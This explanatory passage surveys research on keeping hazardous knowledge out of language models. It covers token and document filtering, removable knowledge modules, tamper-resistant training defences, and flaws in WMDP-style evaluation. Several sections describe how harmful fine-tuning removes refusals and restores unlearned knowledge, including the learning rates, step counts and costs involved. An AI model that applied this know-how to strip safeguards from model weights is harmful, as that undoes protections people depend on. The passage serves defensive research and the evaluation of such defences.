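A crime novel may have one paragraph that explains how to open a lock, and a document filter must either drop the whole novel or keep that paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that removes only the relevant words.

Their classifier labels each token in the training text, and the training program then ignores the tokens labelled as hazardous. For a passage of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the loss becomes

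L = −Σ_t m_t · log π_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where m_t is 0 for a hazardous token and 1 for any other. In this version, which they call loss masking, the model still reads the hazardous words but gets no training in predicting them. In the stricter version, removal, a placeholder also replaces each hazardous token, so the model never sees it. The disadvantage is that the surrounding text makes less sense.

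Small models have too little knowledge of weapons for such an experiment, so Rathi and Radford removed medical content from the training data and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

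The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning. Document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold. Both slowdowns increased with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Document filtering did less well in their fine-tuning test than in *Deep Ignorance*. They retrained their largest models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* had reported a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering over post-training methods. The two teams used different topics, model sizes and filters, and *Deep Ignorance*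 measured performance on exam questions rather than text prediction. The advantage of document filtering may therefore depend heavily on the setting.

The teams also got opposite results on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

Filtering may leave a model unable to refuse questions on a topic it doesn't recognise. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused harmless general requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusal is easy to learn after token filtering because the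 model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. Rathi and Radford generated their first labels from the internal activity of an existing language model and then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce them. Errors in the labels made filtering less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing every token that looks slightly suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text.

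### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A vaccine researcher may need the knowledge that filtering removes, so a developer who filters must train two models to serve both the researcher and the public. Selective gradient masking (Shilov et al., 2025) keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines most of what the model learns from it to a small, designated set of weights. The developer can delete those weights before release.

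Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, develop this idea into a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They add several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ_i m_i · E_i(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E_core is the main part of the layer, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

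When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and learns from every batch. The rest of the model learns from only some of the batches, half of them in the main experiment. A lower share would confine the knowledge more tightly but leave the model worse at virology when the module is on. On ordinary text, the training program sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without it. The developer can remove the virology knowledge after training by switching the module off or deleting it.

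The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The model did about as badly on a subject with its module off as a model trained on text with that subject filtered out, and about as well with the module on as a model trained with the subject included. Serving five versions of the model this way took one training run instead of five. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

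Modules did much better than filtering when only part of the sensitive text was labelled. An unlabelled document passes through a filter and trains the whole model. Rathi and Radford explain that a model trained with routed updates could in principle learn to sort such documents itself, because it already has a place for that kind of knowledge.

There is still little evidence on how well GRAM resists an attacker who has downloaded the weights. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did and much better than unlearning did. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover some of the knowledge. A developer who publishes the weights can delete the modules first, but a hosted model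 that keeps them for approved users would lose this protection if someone stole the full set of weights.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". If the teacher has undergone unlearning, its weights may still hold hazardous knowledge, but little of it appears in its outputs. A student that starts from random weights learns only from those outputs, so it should learn little of the hidden knowledge.

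Lee and colleagues (2025), who are not the MUSE team, tested this. According to Rathi and Radford, a student model trained this way can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because the models had at most 500 million parameters and the fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 500 steps.

Distillation could be useful to a developer whose model was already trained on the hazardous text, because that model can serve as the teacher after unlearning. But the student still needs its own training run, so distillation takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning. The student can also learn any hazardous knowledge that ordinary prompts still elicit from the teacher.

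### How much filtering helps in the largest models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then compared a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP and the unfiltered model 33.7%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above that level. Performance on general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and prose did not drop significantly.

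The result is positive but small, and the model scored so close to chance that it had little knowledge to lose. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized. Chen and colleagues also left open how well the filtered model would resist fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues' choice of filter shows that a classifier's test results can mislead its developers. They compared six ways of finding harmful text, using documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. The smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents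 in the comparison.

The main argument for filtering at frontier scale is that its effect has grown with model size wherever researchers have measured it. They saw this with medicine in Rathi and Radford's models, the sensitive subjects in Roland and colleagues' models, and viruses in the protein models. In each case, as the models got larger, the unfiltered ones improved quickly on the removed subject while the filtered ones improved slowly, so the gap widened.

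But a filtered model can still know a lot about the filtered subject, even when the gap is wide. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and filtering slows its learning about one subject by a factor of 7,000. The model would do as well on that subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues used a little over twice that much computing for each of their models, and their unfiltered model answered more than half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. If the slowdown were 30, the figure for document filtering, the large model would match an unfiltered one trained with about a hundred times as much computing as theirs. The slowdown might be much greater at that scale, since it was still growing at 1.8 billion parameters, but nobody has published a measurement.

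A filter's mistakes also matter more when the model is larger. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few hazardous documents that slip through may teach them a good deal. They are also better at rebuilding a missing capability from harmless facts.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from a later project by Maini and colleagues, one of which had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. That model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and easier to jailbreak with a series of examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. A model doesn't need such knowledge to be rude or willing to obey, and can pick up these traits from almost anywhere.

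The obvious way to settle the question of scale is to compare a frontier model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, but that would mean paying for a second training run. Several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

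## Making released weights resist retraining

Fine-tuning undoes most unlearning methods within a few dozen steps, so some researchers train models before release in the hope that harmful fine-tuning will work poorly on them.

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen of these defences, twelve of them published since 2025, by how each is meant to stop an attack. An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well, and a defence can try to prevent either. Anchoring defences try to keep harmful training from making progress. Self-destruction defences let the training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability. Twelve of the fifteen rely on anchoring.

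### Four templates

All fifteen start from ordinary safety training, with the loss

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights. L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The harmful loss L_h is low when the model gives harmful answers, and the attacker fine-tunes the model to lower it. Each defence adds something to L_align to represent this future attacker. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates for doing so.

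A robust basin trains the model to behave well even when something disturbs it:

L = max_{δ ∈ Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λ·L_c(θ).

Here δ is the disturbance, Δ is the set of all disturbances below a chosen size, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Training searches for the most damaging disturbance, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that disturbance. In Vaccine, an early example, δ acts on the activations at every layer rather than on the weights, because harmful fine-tuning makes those activations drift.

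Information removal tries to leave harmful training with nothing to build on:

L = L_align(θ) − β·L_h(θ) + α·R_purge(θ).

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on harmful text, and R_purge penalises useful structure in the activations that this text produces. The settings β and α weight the two terms. RepNoise (representation noising) measures how far those activations are from random noise in each layer and trains the model to reduce that distance. RMU is similar, but it moves the activations toward a single fixed vector.

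A look-ahead defence simulates the attack during training:

L = L_align(θ) + λ·R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ).

The weights after the simulated attack are θ′, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want in them. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) starts from a model that already has a safeguard and runs fine-tuning attacks of a set length on it. It then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked versions still tend to refuse, or still spread their predictions evenly instead of favouring one answer. CTRAP uses the same template to make the model self-destruct. It simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

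A coupling trap ties harmful progress to general damage without simulating anything:

L = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ).

In SEAM, L_couple is the cosine between two gradients, one from harmful examples and one from ordinary ones. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest. If the cosine is close to −1, the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so a training step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its ordinary answers worse.

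Every template defends against only a limited attacker. The disturbance has a maximum size, the simulated attack has a fixed number of steps, and the noise or the coupling applies only to the weights as released. Zloczower and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps training will eventually move the model outside the region the defence protects.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

To test this argument, they applied six defences to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with answers, for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They did this at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they ran the same attack on the undefended models.

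At 21 points in each run, the team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1 (fully useful). They measured general ability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. The table shows four other runs at the same learning rate.

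| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaks at 0.363, ends at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Some defences did not fail in the way their designers planned. CTRAP was meant to destroy the model under attack, but the model's general ability fell by only 0.073. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment), an anchoring defence, gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily under attack. It did little anchoring on Qwen3, but the attack left the model's answers about as accurate as guessing, so the model was useless to an attacker. With Vaccine, the attack improved the model's general ability.

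VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern, since harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defence lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack began, and few developers would release a model that had lost more than a third of its score. Zloczower and colleagues also note that three passes is a limited budget, so they can't say whether this defence would survive a longer attack.

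The experiment used one random seed and one set of harmful data. It did not include RepNoise or TAR, which Qi and colleagues had tested earlier. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the Qi study overturned conclusions from both methods' original evaluations by changing details such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the fine-tuning data.

A developer could defend against longer attacks by simulating longer ones during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs a long simulated attack, records the total change to the weights, and trains the model to stay safe with that change added. PATCHER can simulate attacks with more steps than TAR because it reuses each attack for many updates, whereas TAR needs a new one for every update.

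On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PATCHER did better than Vaccine, TAR and ordinary safety training in every comparison, but by very different margins. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. After fine-tuning on another, it complied with 71.4% of the same requests, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The attacker chooses the dataset, so a developer should plan for the second result.

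### Why the learning rate changes the ranking

Rosati and colleagues ran the same biology retraining test on published models with other defences as on the *Deep Ignorance* model. These other models were all built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of retraining steps needed to reach 60% on WMDP biology over three runs, each limited to 510 steps.

| Defence | Score before attack (%) | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
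|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2 | not reached | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| SAM-unlearning | 27.5 | not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 22.7 | not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

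The averages of 300 and 223 each include at least one run that stopped at the limit without reaching 60%.

Six of the seven defences seem to hold at the lowest rate, but none lasts 70 steps at the highest. The ranking also changes with the rate. TAR does best at the lowest and highest rates, ending at 30.7% at the lowest, but gradient ascent outlasts it at the two rates in between. Some of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

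With AdamW, the training algorithm in this test, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. By that measure, 510 steps at the lowest rate move the weights about as far as 17 steps at the highest, so the lowest rate amounts to a much shorter attack. Rosati and colleagues also saw that when RepNoise, NPO and gradient ascent resisted retraining, training had entered a region where the loss was nearly flat. Training can stay in such a region for a long time if the steps are small, but larger steps may move it out. Rates above 0.00003 broke the models, which limits how far an attacker can raise the rate.

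Since an attacker can keep the best result, the lowest number in each row matters most. The lowest numbers are 10 steps without a defence, 23 for RMU and circuit breaking, 30 for RepNoise and 66 for TAR. TAR's lead explains why it did so well in Che and colleagues' tests, where the fine-tuning attacks stopped at 16 steps.

The lead nearly disappears when the goal is to remove refusals rather than recover biology knowledge. In a second test at the highest rate, more than 60% of a model's answers to harmful questions were harmful after 40 steps without a defence, 46 steps with TAR and 63 steps with RepNoise. RepNoise had done far better at the lowest rate, with under 10% harmful answers after nearly 2,600 steps.

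### A limit on slowing training

If these defences only delay an attacker, a better one might make the delay long enough to amount to prevention. Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef for this purpose. It makes the weights respond badly to training while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. When SpecDef was strong enough, every ordinary fine-tuning run they tried broke the model. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning, a main reason people download open weights.

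They then proved that if a defence works by slowing training down, an attacker who understands it can restore the original speed with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. In their experiment with a small model, undoing SpecDef meant training a model about four times as large. Making the defence a hundred times stronger raised that to about ten times as large. The defender therefore can't make the attack impractical just by strengthening the defence.

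The theorem assumes some standard features of how networks are built and an attacker with the expertise to carry out the attack. It applies only to defences that slow training the way SpecDef does. TAR, RepNoise and the others in the table don't, but ordinary fine-tuning defeats them anyway.

Even without such an attacker, a defence may slow training less than the theory behind it suggests. Earlier work relied on the inequality

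‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²,

where θ_0 is the released model, θ_t is the model after t steps and θ* is the model the attacker wants. The condition number κ compares how sharply the harmful loss curves in its most and least curved directions. If κ is 1,000, the formula allows up to 37% of the squared distance to remain after 1,000 steps. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit, and the attacker may arrive much sooner. Their own method, BECON, raises κ and also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that each step of harmful training gains little.

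Removing the knowledge first does not guarantee a slow recovery either. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) constructed an example that contains no information about the removed answers and still recovers in one step. They also found that preprocessing that took little compute could erase the *Deep Ignorance* filter's advantage in their test.

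### How to read a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and general ability against the amount of training the attacker has done. This plot, which they call a cost curve, shows much more than a single score at the end of an attack.

Suppose an undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.4 after 100 retraining steps and a defended one after 800. On a plot of harmfulness against steps, the horizontal distance between the two curves is the delay, here 700 steps. If the curves later meet, the defence provided only a delay. If the defended curve is still rising when the test stops, the test was too short to show how harmful the model would eventually become. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so the distance from 100 to 800 steps looks the same as the distance from 10 to 80.

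The curve for general ability has to be read at the same point. If the defended model has lost half its ability by step 800, the attacker has a harmful model that may be too weak to use. An attacker can also save copies during training and keep the best one, so the last point is not always the one to check. The harmfulness score for VAA on Qwen3 was 0.241 at the end of the run but had been 0.363 earlier.

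The start of a retraining curve can make any defence look stronger than it is. In these experiments, the learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, so the early points don't show how quickly an attacker could succeed with a schedule designed for a short run.

### What a claim of resistance should state

"Resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning" says little without the details of the attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define recovery time for a particular attack, as the number of updates until the loss on the attacker's data falls below a threshold. For a set of possible attacks 𝔄, the model's resistance is the shortest of these times:

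τ_𝔄(θ) = inf_{A ∈ 𝔄} τ(θ; A).

A claim therefore covers only the attacks in the set. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), for example, proposes protecting a small, safety-critical part of a released model's weights, but excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part. Its results may hold for a customer who does ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't apply to everyone who downloads the model. Within a stated threat model, a useful claim includes at least five things.

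- Data: what the attacker trained on, and how much of it. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some unlearned models seemed robust when the attacker had only retain-set data, but returned most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had the forget set.
- Steps: the longest run, the number of examples per step, and whether harmfulness was still rising at the end. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues in which developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result from outside testers was several hundred.
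- Learning rates: every rate tried, with the result for each. A tester should go high enough to break the model, so that readers know the range was wide enough.
- Loss of general ability: both what the defence cost before the attack and what the attack cost afterwards. TAR lowered a Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it, though 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.
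- Price: what the whole attack cost, including failed attempts and the work of collecting data.

Hossain and colleagues show how to apply the limit on lost ability. They attacked 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack, and counted only results where the MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than a tenth. Even so, every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Without the limit, some attacks looked successful but badly damaged the model, as when Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

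Published studies rarely report what retraining costs, but a rough estimate is possible. Maiwald and colleagues estimate $50 for 10,000 steps on a model of similar size, or half a cent per step. At that rate, the 56 extra steps that TAR imposed in the biology test cost about 28 cents, and one of Zloczower and colleagues' full runs costs about $17. Trying 40 combinations of settings would multiply the cost, but an attacker who reads the published results may not need to try them all.

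### When a delay is worth having

A delay of this size won't stop a determined attacker, but many people who weaken a model's safeguards are less determined than that. Some do it by accident, when they fine-tune the model for an ordinary purpose on data that includes a few harmful examples. Rosati and colleagues therefore separate safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where someone is. They think slower training helps safety by making safeguards harder to remove by accident. For security, they expect it to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

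Results from Hossain and colleagues support this distinction. The researchers tuned two defences against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. Booster, a look-ahead defence that simulates a single harmful step, cut the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

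Another way to hinder unskilled attackers is to let the attack appear to succeed. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models so that removing their refusals produces fluent answers with critical errors. Across eight attacked models, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. A novice may not notice the errors, but an expert or anyone with a reliable source to check against might. Repeated sampling also weakened the protection. With 64 answers per request, an attack on one model recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models.

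Making retraining slower protects against low-budget users only until someone publishes a modified copy. Once a skilled person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, everyone else can download that version without fine-tuning anything. Thousands of such modified models are already public.

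## Testing what a model still knows

Studies of retraining mostly report WMDP scores, so their conclusions depend on what that test can measure. A model may score badly because it lacks the knowledge, because it refuses to answer, or because a safeguard has left it unable to answer anything. A model that lacks the knowledge may also score fairly well by making educated guesses.

### What WMDP asks

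WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and a smaller set in chemistry. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants work out how a language model might help someone develop a weapon, then write questions that such a person would face along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge between general science and weapons. Each one concerns a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something dangerous. If the dangerous knowledge were how to open a particular bank's vault, a precursor might be how combination locks work, a neighbour how to open a cheaper safe of similar design, and a component how to find one number of the combination. The writers favoured knowledge useful for attack over knowledge useful for defence,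 because a model that loses defensive knowledge is less help to defenders. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team left out some areas of biology altogether because it thought listing them was unsafe.

The main evidence that this proxy works is that models scored about the same on 122 of the dropped biology questions as on the public ones. But both sets came from the same writing process and have the same format, so a guessing habit that raises scores on one probably raises them on the other.

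Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score is less conclusive, because a model may know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. The argument about low scores is reasonable for a model that nobody has tried to make safe, but much weaker after unlearning, because the model may still have the knowledge and fail to show it.

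### What a score near 25% means

In the usual version of the test, a program gives the model each question with its four options, then checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next, so the model doesn't write any text. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of a random guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1273), or 1.2 percentage points, so any score from about 22.6% to 27.4% is consistent with guessing.

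A broken model also scores about 25%. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), three unlearning methods each broke the same model. The three broken versions got 314, 314 and 313 biology questions right, and 528, 528 and 529 cybersecurity questions. If they had guessed independently, their totals would typically have varied by 15 questions or more. The near-identical totals suggest that all three picked the same letter almost every time.

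Scores above 25% are harder to interpret, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. A model that scores 41% may know no biology. If it picks the longest option 76% of the time and guesses at random otherwise, its expected score is 0.76 × 46% + 0.24 × 25% = 41%. It may instead ignore length, know a share k of the answers and guess the rest. Then k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.41, so k is about 0.21, or about 270 questions. It may also know far more than that, if an unlearning method has scrambled most of its answers.

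### Two repairs to the test

To find out which questions can be guessed from their answer options, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models only the options. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three picked the right option for 405 questions. One of these is about what an enzyme does when influenza replicates, and the right option is both the longest and the only one that mentions copying the virus's RNA genome. Removing the 405 left 868 questions.

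One of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models scored 41% on the full test. It got 57% of the 405 easily guessed questions right and 34% of the other 868. The unfiltered model got 73% and 43% of the same two groups right.

Removing the 405 questions only partly repairs the test. Llama 3.3, the best of the three guessers, answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone. About 291 of those are among the 868 questions that remain, which gives it 34%, the same as the filtered model scored when it could see the questions. This suggests that 25% is too low a baseline even for the repaired test, but it doesn't prove that the filtered model was guessing. Llama 3.3 is ten times larger and may have used real biology to rule out options that are false whatever the question.

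The other repair hides the options. The program gives the model the question followed by one possible answer, records how likely the model finds that answer, and repeats this for the other three. For an answer a of n tokens to a question q, the score is

s(a) = (1/n) · Σ_i log π_θ(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_{i−1}),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n prevents short answers from winning just because they are short. An answer of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a total probability of 0.01. One of six tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total of only 0.0007, but its average per token is higher, so it wins. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. That left 1,076.

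Hiding the answer options removes most of the shortcuts, because a model can't compare options it never sees. It also makes the test harder, and the unfiltered model scored only 36%, which leaves little room to measure a loss. One result suggests that hiding the options matters. When the researchers altered the filtered models' activations to bring out correct answers, scores rose surprisingly far with the options shown but not with them hidden. They suspect that the attack relied on general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

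### The share of knowledge removed

A drop from 70% to 40% and a drop from 35% to 30% are hard to compare directly, because the second model had so little to lose. Researchers often convert the drop into a share of what the model originally scored above chance. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is S = k + 0.25(1 − k), so k = (S − 0.25)/0.75. The share of that knowledge which a safeguard removes is then

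R = (S_before − S_after) / (S_before − 0.25).

In Che and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered a model's biology score from 70% to 26%, so R was 44/45, or 98%. The best tampering attack raised the score to 57%, which lowered R to 29%. Anthropic's figure of 33% for its own data filter comes from the same formula.

For the strong *Deep Ignorance* filter, R depends on the version of the test.

| Questions | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) | Share removed (%) |
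|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 46 |
| The 868 that remain after the guessing check | 43.0 | 35.4 | 42 |
| The 1,076 with options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 105 |

The formula counts every point above 25% as knowledge, including points gained by guessing from the options. That skill survives filtering, so R understates how much knowledge the filter removed. If such guessing contributed ten points to both scores on the full test, the true share removed would be 12.9/17.8, or 72%. The figure of 105% is imprecise because the unfiltered model scored only 11.3 points above chance, so a one-point change in the filtered model's score would move R by about 9 percentage points. It is still safe to conclude that the filter removed most of what this version of the test can detect. A developer who quotes R should also give both scores and the version of the test.

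### Written answers

People who misuse a model will ask it to write something, and a multiple-choice score can't show whether it would. Fan, Wang and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) and compared the unlearned models' multiple-choice answers on WMDP biology with their written answers. A separate language model judged whether the correct answer followed from each written answer.

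Models treated with RMU and NPO had nearly the same multiple-choice scores, 27% and 28%, but their written answers differed. On one sample question, both chose the same wrong letter, but when they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment and the RMU model produced an ungrammatical phrase unrelated to the question.

Part of the difference comes from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token and then converts into probabilities. RMU left the logits of the four letters at about their usual level but changed their order. NPO pushed all four close to zero, nearly level with one another, while meaningless tokens received much higher scores. Picking the NPO model's highest-scoring letter therefore meant comparing four tokens that it would never have written.

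Tests that require written answers also revealed more damage to other abilities than multiple-choice tests did. Fan and colleagues report that NPO and RMU did about equally well on a group of multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems in writing. The multiple-choice test MMLU did show some of the damage, with the NPO model scoring 46% and the RMU model 60%.

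For methods that teach a model to decline, the letter score is wrong in the opposite direction and understates their effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train a model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" on the forget set. The test doesn't let the model decline, so its letter score stays fairly high and DPO seems to have failed. The model's written answers showed a much larger effect. DPO also left instruction following and arithmetic close to their original levels.

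To keep the replies gradable, the prompt for these written answers still listed the four options and gave two examples of the expected format, a letter followed by its option. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can produce a coherent choice, and the model can still use the same shortcuts. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss required the model to compose an answer from memory, but neither this test nor the one with hidden options does.

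### Changes inside the model

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, looks at how unlearning changes the weights' effect on different kinds of text. For a collection of texts C and each weight θ_i, it computes

F_i(C; θ) = (1/|C|) · Σ_{x∈C} (∂ℒ(x; θ)/∂θ_i)²,

where ℒ is the usual prediction loss. F_i is large when a small change to that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on those texts. With θ for the original weights and θ′ for the unlearned ones, the shift is

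Δ(C) = ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖.

The researchers measure this shift on the forget set, on "adjacent" text from the same field that the model should still handle, and on Wikipedia text. They also divide the Wikipedia shift by the larger of the other two to get a ratio ρ. Each unlearned model then goes into the first of these classes that fits:

- No-op: every shift is below 1.5%.
- Globally destructive: ρ is at least 0.75 and the Wikipedia shift is above 1%.
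- Partially localised: the forget set shifted more than the adjacent text.
- Collateral-dominant: the adjacent text shifted at least as much as the forget set.

The classification does not use the model's answers. The table shows both the classes and the answers for six of the 12 methods, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general questions. For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 documents from the forget set for about 60 steps.

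| Method | Class | Shift: forget / adjacent / Wikipedia (%) | General questions (%) | Biology, unlearned (%) | Biology, relearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-then-Unlearn (ATU) | No-op | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.21 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| RMU | Partially localised | 7.05 / 6.04 / 0.24 | 64.7 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant | Collateral-dominant | 6.43 / 6.62 / 0.50 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.7 |
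| NPO | Collateral-dominant | 6.06 / 12.24 / 1.85 | 62.9 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
| DPO | Collateral-dominant | 7.60 / 17.82 / 0.22 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 / 6.86 / 15.26 | 26.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

Among the models that still worked, those with the lowest scores after unlearning regained the most. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, Adaptive-RMU regained 30 points, RMU 27, NPO 16 and DPO 6. All of these models returned to within about a point of the original biology score, so each regained roughly what it had lost. A ranking by points regained would therefore favour DPO, even though it had suppressed very little.

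The ATU row helps rule out the possibility that the 50 documents simply taught the models biology. ATU had left its model almost unchanged, and the same training raised that model's score by only 0.7 points.

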